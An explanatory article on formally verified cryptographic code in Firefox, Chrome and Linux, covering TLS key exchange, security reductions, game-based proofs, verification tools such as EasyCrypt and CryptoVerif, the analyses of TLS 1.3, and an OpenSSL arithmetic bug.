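# Machine-checked cryptographic code in mainstream browsers: from paper proofs to Firefox, Chrome and Linux

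## What a browser's cryptographic code does and what can be proved about it

Cryptographic code is the part of a program that keeps data secret and detects tampering. In a web browser, it establishes keys with a server, encrypts the traffic and checks signatures. Machine-checked cryptographic code comes with a mathematical proof that it computes what a written definition prescribes, and another program can check that proof step by step. This guarantee is narrower than the phrase "verified cryptography" suggests. Firefox has shipped such code since 2017 and Chrome since 2018, and the Linux kernel followed.

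### From an https address to an encrypted page

When a browser opens an https address, it and the server first set up an encrypted channel using TLS (Transport Layer Security). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) designed this protocol to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. The IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026) is the current standard for the latest version, TLS 1.3.

A browser and a server usually share no secret beforehand, so they have to create one while an eavesdropper records everything they send. They use an elliptic curve, which is a set of points whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a fixed point G to itself k times gives the point kG. A computer does this quickly even when k has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG. The browser picks a random number a and sends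 aG. The server picks b and sends bG. The browser then computes a(bG) and the server computes b(aG), which are the same point, and both derive their encryption keys from it.

X25519, defined in *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, 2016), is this computation on Curve25519, whose points satisfy v² = u³ + 486662u² + u modulo the prime 2^255 − 19. Only the u-coordinates travel over the network, as 32-byte strings, and G is the point with u = 9. P-256 is an older curve from the US standards institute NIST, with a different prime. According to Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 Compliance Requirements*, which restates the rules in RFC 8446 (the first text of TLS 1.3), every application must support P-256 for key exchange and should support X25519. Many servers also use P-256 to sign the exchange and so prove their identity. After that, a cipher such as AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypts the page.

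In November 2025, Mozilla set its cryptographic library to combine X25519 by default with ML-KEM, a key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers.

Firefox takes its cryptography from Network Security Services (NSS), which Mozilla's *Network Security Services (NSS)* describes as a set of libraries for building security-enabled client and server applications. Mozilla's *NSS API Structure* explains that the bottom layer of NSS, named freebl, carries out the cryptographic operations. The layers above it handle certificates, keys and the TLS protocol. Chrome and Android use BoringSSL, which Google's *BoringSSL* introduces as a fork of OpenSSL, the widely used open-source library. Both NSS and BoringSSL contain far more code than the few routines that compute X25519 and P-256.

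### Three kinds of guarantee

Someone who calls X25519 "proved secure" could mean any of three things. They are separate theorems about separate objects.

A security theorem concerns the scheme on paper. It describes an experiment in which an attacker sees aG and bG and tries to tell the derived key from a random string, and it relates the attacker's success to a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, gives the usual form: for every attacker A on the scheme there exists a solver B for the hard problem, such that

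p_A ≤ p_B + ε and t_B ≤ t_A + δ.

Here p is a probability of success, t is a running time, and ε and δ are ideally very small. So a fast and successful attacker would yield a fast and successful solver, which is the core of what cryptographers call a security reduction. The guarantee depends on the problem being hard, which nobody has proved, and it does not cover any program.

Functional correctness is a property of the program and does not involve attackers. Verifiers usually write it as a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the program then guarantees. For X25519, the specification would be roughly that for all 32-byte strings k and u, stored in memory that the program may use, the call ends with the output buffer holding exactly X25519(k, u) and no other memory changed. The memory requirements matter because a C program that writes past the end of a buffer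 can corrupt or expose secrets even if its arithmetic is correct. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, notes that most of the tools it compares routinely prove memory safety.

The third kind of theorem is about what the program gives away while it runs. An attacker who shares the machine, or who times the replies over a network, sees more than the output. To reason about this, verifiers fix a leakage model, a list of the things that such an attacker may observe. The common choice is every branch the program takes and every memory address it touches. Write L(k, u) for the full record of these during one run. Secret independence is then the statement that for every public u and any two secrets k₁ and k₂,

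L(k₁, u) = L(k₂, u).

Programmers call this "constant-time" code, which Barbosa and colleagues consider a bit of a misnomer, because the running time may vary as long as secrets do not influence it. For example, a message twice as long may take twice as long to encrypt. Some models also account for the operand sizes of instructions such as division, whose duration can depend on their inputs. None of the models described here covers attacks like Spectre, in which the processor executes instructions speculatively and leaves traces that are not apparent from the program text.

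None of these theorems implies either of the others, and X25519 makes it easy to see why. Suppose a programmer forgets a carry in the multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19. The scheme is as secure as before and the program may take the same branches for every key, but on some inputs it returns the wrong point. (In an extreme case, a program that always returns 32 zero bytes leaks nothing at all through its timing and gives every user the same key.)

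Correct code can also leak secrets. X25519 works through the secret k bit by bit, and at each step it swaps two intermediate values or leaves them in place, depending on the bit. The obvious way to write this is with a branch, "if the bit is 1, swap". That code gives the right result for every k and every u, so it could be proved functionally correct, but the sequence of branches it takes reveals k. Careful programmers replace the branch with arithmetic. For a bit s and two machine words x and y, they compute m = −s, which is a word of all zeros or all ones, and t = m AND (x XOR y). They then replace x by x XOR t and y by y XOR t. The processor executes the same instructions whether or not the values are swapped.

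A program can be correct and free of leaks and still implement an insecure scheme. If a designer replaced the curve with ordinary multiplication modulo a prime, each side would send a·9 instead of aG, and an eavesdropper could find a by dividing by 9.

### Why testing is weak here

Testing is the usual basis for trusting software, but it gives less assurance for the arithmetic inside X25519, where the errors that matter can be extremely rare. A processor works on 64-bit words, so the program stores each 255-bit number in several pieces (limbs) and carries from one to the next. Some carries happen only when several limbs are close to their maximum at the same time, so code that mishandles such a carry still gives correct results for almost all inputs.

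There are about 5.8 × 10^76 numbers below 2^255, too many to test them all. Testing a random sample is little help against rare errors. If an error affected one input in 2^64, a hypothetical but plausible rate, a machine running a billion random tests per second would need nearly 600 years on average to find it. Barbosa and colleagues write that testing "cannot be complete" for inputs of this size.

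An error that would almost never occur on random inputs can still harm users, because an attacker can choose the input. In a key exchange the other party supplies the point, and an attacker can read the open-source code, find the faulty carry and work backwards to a point that triggers it. The intermediate values also depend on the secret, so the attacker may be able to choose a point for which the computation goes wrong only if the next secret bit is 1. Whether the connection then succeeds or fails reveals that bit. Barbosa and colleagues cite an arithmetic bug in OpenSSL that led to the recovery of an entire key.

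This kind of attack needs many attempts against the same secret. The new TLS text forbids implementations from reusing a key share across connections, which should prevent the attack on key exchange in implementations that comply. The rule doesn't protect a server's signing key, which stays the same across connections.

Expert review is the other traditional safeguard, and its record is mixed. Barbosa and colleagues count 24 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's cryptographic library between January 2016 and May 2019, despite heavy use and scrutiny. They also describe how a faulty fix for one timing leak in TLS opened the way to a second, named Lucky 13, and how OpenSSL's fix for Lucky 13 led to a third. In *HACL\*, in Mozilla Firefox* (2018), Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues explained Mozilla's turn to proofs by pointing to errors in code written by very skilled programmers and cryptographers.

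### What a machine-checked proof consists of

A proof covers all 2^255 inputs at once, the way algebra covers every value of a variable, without running the program. Most of this reasoning is done with two kinds of tool.

A proof assistant, such as Coq (since renamed Rocq), F* or Lean, is a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step. Proof assistants suit arguments with mathematical structure, such as the proof that X25519's loop computes kP for a given point P. The proof shows by induction that after each step the two intermediate values are jP and (j+1)P, where j is the number formed by the bits of k read so far. If the next bit is 0, the new pair is 2jP and (2j+1)P. If it is 1, the new pair is (2j+1)P and (2j+2)P. Both pairs fit the pattern, and after the last bit j equals k, so the first value is kP. A person has to find this pattern, and the proof assistant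 checks that the result follows from it.

An SMT solver needs less human help but can prove less. It decides automatically whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For the branch-free swap above, the solver is set to find a bit s and two 64-bit words x and y for which the result differs from that of an ordinary "if". It shows by logic, without trying all 2^129 combinations, that no such values exist, which proves that the two always give the same result. F* passes many such obligations to a solver named Z3, which saves the human author much tedious work. According to Barbosa and colleagues, solvers can struggle with the harder mathematics of cryptographic code.

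Both tools prove a program against a specification, which should be short enough for people to read and compare with the published standard. The HACL* library in Firefox starts from a version of the standard transcribed into F*. The essential part of the specification is even shorter for Fiat-Crypto, which generates Chrome's arithmetic code. BoringSSL's *Fiat* explained to maintainers that only the prime 2^255 − 19 is normative in the parameter file for Curve25519. The other parameters, including how many pieces represent each number, are hints for the compiler. A bad hint may produce slow code or none, but it should not produce wrong code.

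If someone had typed the wrong prime, such as 2^255 − 17, the generator would have produced code with a valid proof for the wrong function. Ordinary testing would catch this mistake at once, because it changes nearly every answer and the results wouldn't match the test vectors in Langley's document. Proofs are more useful for catching rare errors, which tests can miss.

A reader therefore has to trust the specification or check it by eye. It is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish what it is meant to. Barbosa and colleagues also list the F* type-checker and Z3 for an F* development, and Coq and the C compiler for Fiat-Crypto. The C compiler matters to both browsers whenever the verified product is C source, because the processor executes the compiler's output. Compilers are a particular danger to secret independence: Barthe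 calls it well known that mainstream compilers break the property by introducing branches. A compiler that recognised the branch-free swap could turn it back into an "if" to make the code faster, without changing any output. Beurdouche and colleagues listed the trusted code as a problem and named less trust in their own tools as a goal.

### Where the proofs stop

The verification boundary is the line between code that a proof covers and code that people trust without one. In Firefox, the unverified side includes hand-written C functions that check that the server's point is 32 bytes long, can compare it with twelve known bad values, and reject a result that is all zeros. Between the checks on the point and the check on the result, another short C function passes the secret and the point to HACL*. To do so, it drops a marker that protects both inputs from being overwritten. A comment justifies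 this by citing a postcondition of the HACL* code that only the output changes. The unverified code therefore relies on a theorem about the verified code, but has no proof of its own. If a programmer had reversed the test for zeros, every theorem about HACL* would still hold, but Firefox would refuse good connections.

In Chrome, a single primitive has contained both verified and unverified code. The *boringssl notes* (2020), written while looking for a way to verify one operation fully, divide the Curve25519 code into operations on scalars, on curve points and on field elements, which are numbers modulo the prime. Fiat-Crypto supplied the verified field arithmetic, and older code supplied other parts of the same file, according to the header comment in DragonFly BSD's copy. For a time, the P-256 subtraction routine did not finish building in Coq within a week, and only an abandoned, partly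 unverified prototype could produce the P-256 file.

People also edit verified code after the proof. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* describes hand edits to some generated C files, to suit the addition instructions of different platforms, and to generated assembly. The developers reran a checker to confirm that the edited assembly still computes the right function, and they rely on unit tests for the changes that let a debugger trace the call stack.

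Browsers mostly ship the second kind of guarantee, functional correctness, for selected primitives or parts of them. The HACL* code in Firefox is also verified for memory safety and secret independence, before a C compiler processes it. The scheme's security theorem is proved separately, usually by other people, and assumes, among other things, that a and b are truly random, which no theorem about the multiplication can ensure. Certificate checks, the handling of TLS messages and the rest of the browser need their own assurance. Mozilla's *NSS 3.129 release notes* list a fresh import of HACL*, so the verified code remains in use. But in August 2026, Mozilla's *NSS 3.127 release notes* (2026) listed a heap-buffer overflow, a write or read beyond the end of allocated memory, in NSS's routine for encrypting stored keys.

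## Security proofs on paper and by machine, 1982–2018

For more than twenty years, cryptographers wrote and checked their security proofs on paper. They began to use computers for this work in the mid-2000s, after finding gaps in published proofs. A small encryption scheme can illustrate both kinds of proof.

### Security by reduction

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that encryption can hide a message perfectly, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the key is at least as long as the message, which is impractical for web traffic. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a goal that short keys can meet, which is that an attacker with limited computing time should have only a tiny probability of success. In *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, Barthe, Crespo and colleagues trace security reductions back to this work. A security reduction turns any successful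 attacker into a solver for a problem assumed to be hard.

For the example, take two parties who share a secret key k, and a function F that turns the key and an n-bit input into an n-bit output. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a new random n-bit string r and sends the pair

(r, F_k(r) XOR m).

The receiver computes F_k(r) and XORs it with the second part to recover m. Without r, the same message would always produce the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper could tell when the sender repeated a message. Goldwasser and Micali had made encryption random for this reason.

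The security experiment for this scheme starts with a random key and a secret random bit b. The attacker submits two messages, m₀ and m₁, and receives an encryption of m_b. It may do this q times, with new messages each time, and then guesses b. Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of guessing correctly and 1/2. An attacker with almost no advantage cannot tell which of its two messages was encrypted.

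The hard problem here is to tell F from R, a function whose outputs are all independent random strings. F is a pseudorandom function (PRF) if no efficient program that can query F_k, but does not know the key k, can tell F_k from R. The program's PRF advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 when it queries F_k and when it queries R. In practice, F would be a cipher such as AES. Nobody has proved that AES is a PRF, but decades of attempts to disprove it have failed.

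### Two game hops

Cryptographers usually prove such a theorem with a sequence of games. Game 0 is the experiment itself. In each game hop, they change one detail and bound how much the change can affect the attacker's chance of guessing b. They stop when they reach a game in which they can calculate that chance directly.

Game 1 uses the random function R in place of F_k. If some attacker A did noticeably better in one of these games than in the other, a reduction would turn A into a program B that can tell F_k from R. B picks b itself and runs A. For each pair of messages A submits, B chooses a random r, queries the function it has been given on r, and XORs the answer with m_b. When A finishes, B outputs 1 if A guessed correctly. A is playing Game 0 if B's function is F_k and Game 1 if it is R. A's probability of guessing correctly therefore differs between the two games by exactly the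 PRF advantage of B, which makes q queries and takes hardly longer than A.

Game 2 drops the function altogether and picks a new random string y for every encryption. It differs from Game 1 only if some r occurs twice, because R would then return the same string as before. Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, made this kind of step precise by writing games as programs. Both games can share one program for encryption, with a table T of the strings used so far and a flag named bad:

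```
r ← random n-bit string
y ← random n-bit string
if T[r] already has a value:
    bad ← true
    y ← T[r]              (Game 1 only)
T[r] ← y
return (r, y XOR m_b)
```

The programs are identical until the flag is set. Bellare and Rogaway's "fundamental lemma" is that the attacker's chances in two such games differ by at most the probability that the flag is set in one of them. They add that either game will do, since nothing that happens after the flag is set can change the probability of setting it.

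This probability is easy to bound. There are q(q−1)/2 pairs of encryptions, and two independent n-bit strings coincide with probability 1/2^n, so a repeat has probability at most q(q−1)/2^(n+1), which is slightly less than q²/2^(n+1). In Game 2, each message is XORed with a random string that occurs nowhere else. The result is itself a uniformly random string whichever message went in, so the attacker learns nothing about b and guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2. Adding up the two hops gives

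advantage of A ≤ PRF advantage of B + q²/2^(n+1).

For n = 128 and q = 2^40, the last term is 2^80/2^129 = 2^−49, or about one in 560 trillion, after roughly 18 terabytes of messages. If F is AES, a correction is needed because AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, while a random function sometimes does. The correction adds at most another 2^−49, bringing the total to at most 2^−48.

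With n = 64, the theorem stops giving a useful guarantee much sooner. After 2^32 encryptions, or 34 gigabytes, the last term is 1/2 and the bound no longer rules out any attack. The term also reflects a real weakness, because an eavesdropper who sees the same r twice can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels F_k(r) and leaves the XOR of the two messages.

Early proofs did not provide such numbers because they were asymptotic. They showed only that any attacker whose running time grows polynomially with the key length has a chance of success that eventually falls below every inverse polynomial. An engineer cannot learn from this whether 64 bits are enough. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues trace the alternative, concrete security, to Bellare and Rogaway's earlier work on authentication protocols and on DES, the US encryption standard before AES. Bellare and Rogaway later applied the approach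 to triple encryption, in which the sender encrypts with three separate keys in turn. If the cipher is treated as ideal and has the key and block lengths of DES, an attacker needs about 2^55 queries to reach an advantage of 1/2 against encryption with one key, 2^55.5 with two keys, and at least 2^78.5 with three.

### Why paper proofs lost trust

The proof for triple encryption uses at least ten games, and some of its steps are far less obvious than the ones above. Such long proofs are hard to referee. The best-known failure involved OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding), a way of preparing messages for RSA, the oldest widely used public-key cipher.

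OAEP was meant to withstand a stronger attacker, who can also obtain decryptions of any ciphertext except the target. The example scheme fails against this chosen-ciphertext attack. Given a target (r, c), the attacker flips the last bit of c, requests the decryption of the modified ciphertext, and receives the secret message with its last bit flipped.

OAEP works with a function f, such as RSA, that anyone can compute with the public key but that only the owner of the secret key can invert. It uses two hash functions, G and H, and a random string r of k₀ bits:

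s = G(r) XOR (m followed by k₁ zeros)

t = H(s) XOR r

ciphertext = f(s followed by t)

The receiver inverts f, recovers r as t XOR H(s), and computes s XOR G(r). If the result does not end in k₁ zeros, the receiver rejects the ciphertext. The idea is that anyone who alters a ciphertext blindly will spoil the zeros.

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway offered a proof that OAEP resists chosen-ciphertext attacks whenever its underlying function is one-way, meaning that nobody without the secret key can recover a random input from the function's output. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the argument covers only attackers who make all their decryption requests before they see the target ciphertext.

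Shoup also explained why the gap was hard to close. A one-way function may reveal half of its input. Suppose f(s, t) is s in the clear followed by g(t), and anyone can turn g(t) into g(t XOR d) for any chosen d. The attacker reads s from the target, chooses a change D to the message, and sets s′ = s XOR (D followed by zeros). It then turns g(t) into g(t′), where t′ = t XOR H(s) XOR H(s′). The receiver computes t′ XOR H(s′), which equals t XOR H(s), the original r. The zeros are therefore intact, so the receiver returns m XOR D, and the attacker recovers m by XORing with D.

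This f is contrived, and nobody knows how to do the same to RSA. Shoup proposed a modified scheme with a valid proof. In the same year Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern kept OAEP as it was and instead assumed that even the s part of the input is hard to recover. They showed that for RSA this is in principle no stronger than assuming the whole input is hard to recover, because someone with a program that finds s can run it twice on related inputs and work out the whole input. Both runs have to succeed, which makes the theorem looser.

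According to Barthe, in *Computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, Pointcheval filled gaps in the repaired proof of 2001 in 2004, and in 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found that the definition of security needed clarifying. None of these problems broke OAEP itself. But for seven years, people had relied on a theorem that its proof did not establish, even though many experts had studied the scheme.

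Bellare and Rogaway thought that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that the field "may be approaching a crisis of rigor". Shai Halevi wrote, "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify". Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues quote both passages in *Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer* (2011). In *A plausible approach to computer-aided cryptographic proofs* (June 2005), Halevi proposed an automated tool to help cryptographers write and check the routine parts of their arguments. If games are programs, a hop from one game to the next is a program transformation, and compilers had been transforming programs for decades. Bellare and Rogaway wrote that the possibility of such tools was one of their reasons for writing games as code.

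Not everyone thought the field needed better checking. In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because it can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not whether the theorem is worth having. The narrower worry about errors was justified, though. Barbosa and colleagues mention OCB2, an encryption mode in an ISO standard, which cryptographers believed was secure until others found attacks on it.

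### CryptoVerif and automatic rewriting

In November 2005, five months after Halevi's proposal, Bruno Blanchet presented a working tool, later known as CryptoVerif, in *A Computationally Sound Mechanized Prover for Security Protocols*. A short version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2006. CryptoVerif searches for the sequence of games automatically. The user describes Game 0 in a small language for processes that exchange messages, and states each assumption as a pair of programs that an attacker can hardly tell apart.

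In the example, one program in the pair answers each query x with F_k(x). The other repeats its earlier answer if x has been queried before, and otherwise returns a new random string. This second program is the random function R, written so that a tool can work with it. Exchanging one program for the other in a proof adds the PRF advantage to the security bound.

A run on the example would go roughly as follows. CryptoVerif first checks that the key k occurs only inside calls to F, replaces those calls with the search, and adds the PRF advantage to a running total. The i-th encryption now contains a test of whether r_i equals some earlier r_j. Both are independent random strings, so the tool replaces the test with "false" and adds the probability of a repeat, about q²/2^(n+1). This leaves y_i XOR m_b, where y_i is random and occurs nowhere else, so a built-in rule for XOR lets the tool replace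 the expression with y_i alone. The bit b no longer appears in anything the attacker receives, so CryptoVerif reports a proof and its bound.

These are the same hops as in a proof on paper, but the tool finds them. When it cannot find a proof, the user can suggest a step. This failure means only that none of the tool's transformations led to a proof, and the scheme may still be secure.

Blanchet's paper covers public-key encryption, signatures, message authentication codes and hash functions, with an active attacker who takes part in many sessions at once. According to Barbosa and colleagues, CryptoVerif is particularly good for protocols, whose games split into many cases that are tedious to work through by hand. Its users have to trust the tool, since no separate program checks its output.

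### A logic for comparing two programs

*Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs* introduced CertiCrypt in 2009, a framework designed to put trust ahead of automation. A person devises the games and the reasons why each hop between them is valid, and Coq checks everything from first principles. EasyCrypt followed in 2011 as a separate program that passes much of the detail to SMT solvers. Both are built on probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL), a logic for proving statements about two programs at a time.

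A statement in this logic has the form

⊨ c₁ ~ c₂ : Ψ ⇒ Φ.

Here c₁ and c₂ are programs that may make random choices. The precondition Ψ and the postcondition Φ are relations between the memories of c₁ and c₂, where a program's memory is the values of all its variables. For example, Φ could be "x in the first program equals y in the second".

For programs without random choices, the statement means that if they start in memories related by Ψ, they end in memories related by Φ. A program that makes random choices has many possible final memories, each with its own probability. The statement then holds if, for any two initial memories related by Ψ, there is a joint probability distribution over pairs of final memories in which the first memory is distributed like the output of c₁, the second is distributed like the output of c₂, and every pair that can occur satisfies Φ. Mathematicians call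 such a joint distribution a coupling. In effect, one can run the programs side by side and correlate their random choices in any way that leaves each program's own output distribution unchanged.

Couplings lead to inequalities between probabilities. If event A in the first program never occurs in the coupling without event B in the second, then

Pr[c₁ : A] ≤ Pr[c₂ : B].

The last step of the example shows why it is useful to choose the coupling. One program picks a random string y and outputs y XOR m, and the other outputs a random string z. The user couples each y with z = y XOR m, so the outputs are always equal, whereas they would usually differ if both programs picked the same string. This coupling is valid because the map from y to y XOR m is a bijection, so z is uniformly random whenever y is. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues show that the whole argument takes a three-line script in the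 first version of EasyCrypt. The user supplies the map, and a solver confirms that applying it twice gives back the original string.

The hop from Game 1 to Game 2 needs an "up to bad" step, because the games agree only while no r has repeated. Write b′ for the attacker's guess, and ⟨1⟩ and ⟨2⟩ for the values of variables in each game. The statement to prove is

⊨ Game 1 ~ Game 2 : true ⇒ (not bad⟨2⟩ → (b, b′)⟨1⟩ = (b, b′)⟨2⟩).

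The user couples the games so that they make the same random choices, and supplies an invariant: as long as the flag is down, the tables T are equal. EasyCrypt then produces the remaining conditions and a solver checks them. It follows that

Pr[Game 1 : b′ = b] ≤ Pr[Game 2 : b′ = b or bad] ≤ Pr[Game 2 : b′ = b] + Pr[Game 2 : bad].

The reverse inequality follows in the same way, so the two probabilities differ by at most Pr[Game 2 : bad], as in Bellare and Rogaway's lemma. The user also has to assume that the attacker always finishes, which paper proofs seldom mention. Otherwise, one game might run forever after the flag is set while the other finishes.

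The user still has two things to prove. The first is a bound on the probability that an r repeats. Using EasyCrypt's separate logic for bounding the probability of a single event, the user shows that the i-th encryption repeats an earlier r with probability at most (i−1)/2^n, then adds up these bounds. The second is the hop from Game 0 to Game 1. The user writes B as a program and proves that running it with F_k gives the same result as Game 0 and running it with R gives the same result as Game 1. All of this follows the paper proof closely, and Barbosa and colleagues consider EasyCrypt the closest of the tools to what cryptographers write by hand.

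EasyCrypt is more convenient than CertiCrypt, but it requires more trust in the tool itself. CertiCrypt defines mathematically what its programs mean, and every rule of its logic is a theorem in Coq. EasyCrypt's rules are built into the tool. As Barthe notes, EasyCrypt contains no formal definition of program meaning, so one can't state within it that a rule is sound. An error in a rule, in its implementation or in a solver could make EasyCrypt accept a false theorem.

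### What the machine-checked proofs cost

Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues compared the sizes of proof scripts in the two systems when they presented EasyCrypt. The first four schemes below are ElGamal encryption, a variant that uses a hash function, a signature scheme, and Cramer–Shoup encryption, which resists chosen-ciphertext attacks.

| Scheme | CertiCrypt, lines | EasyCrypt, lines |
|---|---|---|
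| ElGamal | 565 | 190 |
| Hashed ElGamal | 1,255 | 243 |
| Full-Domain Hash | 2,035 | 509 |
| Cramer–Shoup | – | 1,637 |
| OAEP | 11,162 | – |

Where both columns have a figure, EasyCrypt scripts are three to five times shorter. The people who built both tools estimated that development was also about ten times faster, but they had already proved several of these schemes once, so newcomers might have gained less. Even so, a cryptographer might consider writing 190 lines for ElGamal, whose paper proof fits on a page.

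The team began with OAEP's security against chosen-plaintext attacks, then took on the theorem that had caused so much trouble, its security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. *Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP* describes the resulting CertiCrypt proof, which relies on the repaired assumption. Along the way, the team fixed small errors that had remained in the published proofs, including Pointcheval's of 2004. Anyone can rerun the check with a small proof checker, without reading the proof's 11,162 lines. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues wrote that CertiCrypt took a "high level of Coq expertise and a lot of time".

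The theorem itself is less comforting than its proof. Suppose that an attacker takes time t_A and makes q_D decryption requests, q_G queries to G and q_H queries to H. By the machine-checked theorem, one can turn it into a solver that produces a list of candidates for s and takes time

t ≤ t_A + q_D · q_G · q_H · T_f,

where T_f is the time for computing f once. The success probabilities differ only by terms that are tiny for realistic parameters. The running time is the problem. With 2^30 decryption requests and 2^60 queries to each hash function, the solver may need 2^150 computations of f. Experts commonly put the cost of breaking 2048-bit RSA at around 2^112 operations, so a solver this slow would contradict nothing that they believe about RSA. Against an attacker of that size, the theorem gives no real protection. (A smaller attacker leads to a faster solver, and the theorem regains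 its force.) Checking the proof by machine did not change this, but it did remove any doubt about what the bound is.

The proof also treats G and H as random functions that everyone can query. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and cryptographers disagree about how much such proofs are worth, although most regard them as strong evidence. The experiment also idealises decryption by returning the same error for every rejected ciphertext. A server that reports different errors for different faults, or takes longer over some of them, gives the attacker information that the experiment leaves out. Attacks that exploit this information are called padding oracle attacks, and Barthe, Crespo and colleagues list them among the best-known breaks of schemes with security proofs.

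### Protocols as symbols

Another community had been checking protocols by machine for much longer, using a simpler model of cryptography. In this symbolic model, which goes back to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, messages are formal expressions instead of strings of bits. Encryption is a symbol Enc, with the single rule Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m. The attacker controls the network and can combine any expressions it has seen, but it can only apply the rules, so it reads m if it has all of k and learns nothing otherwise. Both error terms in the example scheme disappear, because the model treats F as perfect and assumes that two random values r never coincide. The model also misses the bit-flipping attack unless the modeller adds rules for XOR. These simplifications let tools search through protocols that are far too large for game-based proofs. Gavin Lowe drew many researchers to this method when he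 discovered an attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol in which a dishonest participant relays messages between two honest ones. The leading tools today are ProVerif, which is mostly automatic, and Tamarin, which also lets its user guide the search. Both can cover an unlimited number of sessions, but they may not finish, because no algorithm can decide all such questions.

Blanchet (2009), in *CryptoVerif*, aimed to combine the automation of this approach with cryptographers' more realistic model. In practice, researchers have used both, and TLS 1.3 was the largest test.

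### The analyses of TLS 1.3

Versions of TLS before 1.3 went through a long cycle of attacks and patches. Barbosa and colleagues report that academics had little part in designing these versions and at first studied only simplified cores of the protocol. For TLS 1.3, the IETF instead invited analyses while the text was still changing. The standard went through 28 drafts before it was published in 2018.

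One of the first results concerned resumption, in which a browser and a server that have already communicated reuse a shared key and skip the certificates. Cremers and colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin and found a potential attack that would let an adversary impersonate a client during resumption. The designers fixed it in draft 11. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi then used ProVerif to study features including 0-RTT mode, in which the client sends data with its first message, before the server has replied. They found an attack on how clients prove their identity in this mode, and draft 13 removed it. They also used CryptoVerif to produce computational proofs, which complemented ProVerif's symbolic analysis. Cremers and colleagues later modelled draft 21 in Tamarin and found behaviour that ruled out some of the stronger authentication guarantees one might have expected.

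These were logical flaws, in which honest parties end up with different views of whom they are talking to. They depend on how several modes of the protocol interact, so a person who checks one mode at a time can easily miss them. Analysing TLS 1.3 took about an hour in ProVerif, and about a week and 100 gigabytes of memory in Tamarin. Barbosa and colleagues consider it just as important that researchers could update a machine-checked model when a new draft appeared, whereas a paper proof was often out of date within months.

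The analysts also influenced the design. The IETF changed how TLS derives its keys, so that each key has a single purpose and a proof can treat it separately. It also made the parties authenticate more of their earlier conversation. Barbosa and colleagues write that these changes had a negligible effect on speed and made it feasible to analyse the protocol. This suggests that the analysis succeeded partly because the designers cooperated with the analysts, and that the same tools would achieve less without that cooperation.

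Most of this work concerned models that researchers had written by hand from the drafts. A model could differ from the draft, and a browser's code could differ from both. One project, by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, came closer to real software. They implemented the record layer, the part of TLS that encrypts traffic once the keys exist, in F* and proved its security. A similar project for TLS 1.2, miTLS, had already exposed flaws in that version. Firefox and Chrome kept their own TLS code.

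The models also left out the layers below the protocol. They assumed that certificates link keys to the right servers, that random numbers are unpredictable, and that nobody measures how long a computation takes. ProVerif and Tamarin represent X25519 as an operation with the rule a(bG) = b(aG), and CryptoVerif represents it as a group in which a certain problem is hard. Both approaches assume that the multiplication is correct, so none of the analyses of TLS 1.3 could have revealed a dropped carry in an implementation.

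## Arithmetic bugs and the first proofs about real code, 2012–2016

Protocol analysts assumed that the arithmetic in cryptographic libraries was correct, but programmers kept finding bugs in it. One bug in OpenSSL let an attacker recover a server's private key. From 2013 onwards, several research groups published machine-checked proofs about working cryptographic code, but browser developers did not adopt their results.

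### A remainder that came out wrong

The coordinates of points on P-256 are numbers modulo p = 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1. When a program multiplies two of them, it gets a product of up to 512 bits and needs the remainder modulo p. The special form of p makes division unnecessary. The program rearranges the 32-bit pieces of the product into nine numbers, then adds and subtracts these to get a sum S that is at most a few times larger than p. It then subtracts the right multiple of p from S to get the remainder.

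OpenSSL 0.9.8g estimated this multiple as c·p, where c is the part of S that did not fit into 256 bits (S = t + c·2^256, with t below 2^256). It subtracted c·p from S, kept the lowest 256 bits of the result, and subtracted p once more if the remaining value was at least p.

The mistake is easier to see with small numbers. Suppose the prime is 13 and the computer can store only numbers below 16, so that 16 replaces 2^256.

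- For S = 40, the program writes 40 = 8 + 2·16, so c = 2. It computes 40 − 2·13 = 14, subtracts 13 once more and returns 1, which is correct.
- For S = 47, it writes 47 = 15 + 2·16, so c is again 2. It computes 47 − 2·13 = 21, which does not fit below 16, so the computer drops 16 and keeps 5. The program returns 5, but the correct remainder is 8.

With the real prime, this happens for positive c only if t lies within about 6·2^224 of 2^256. Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues put the probability of an error in a random multiplication below 10/2^29, or about one in 54 million, in *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*. OpenSSL's random tests missed the bug. Someone reported wrong answers on the developers' mailing list in 2007, and the code was fixed in the next version. The developers apparently regarded the bug as a minor functional defect.

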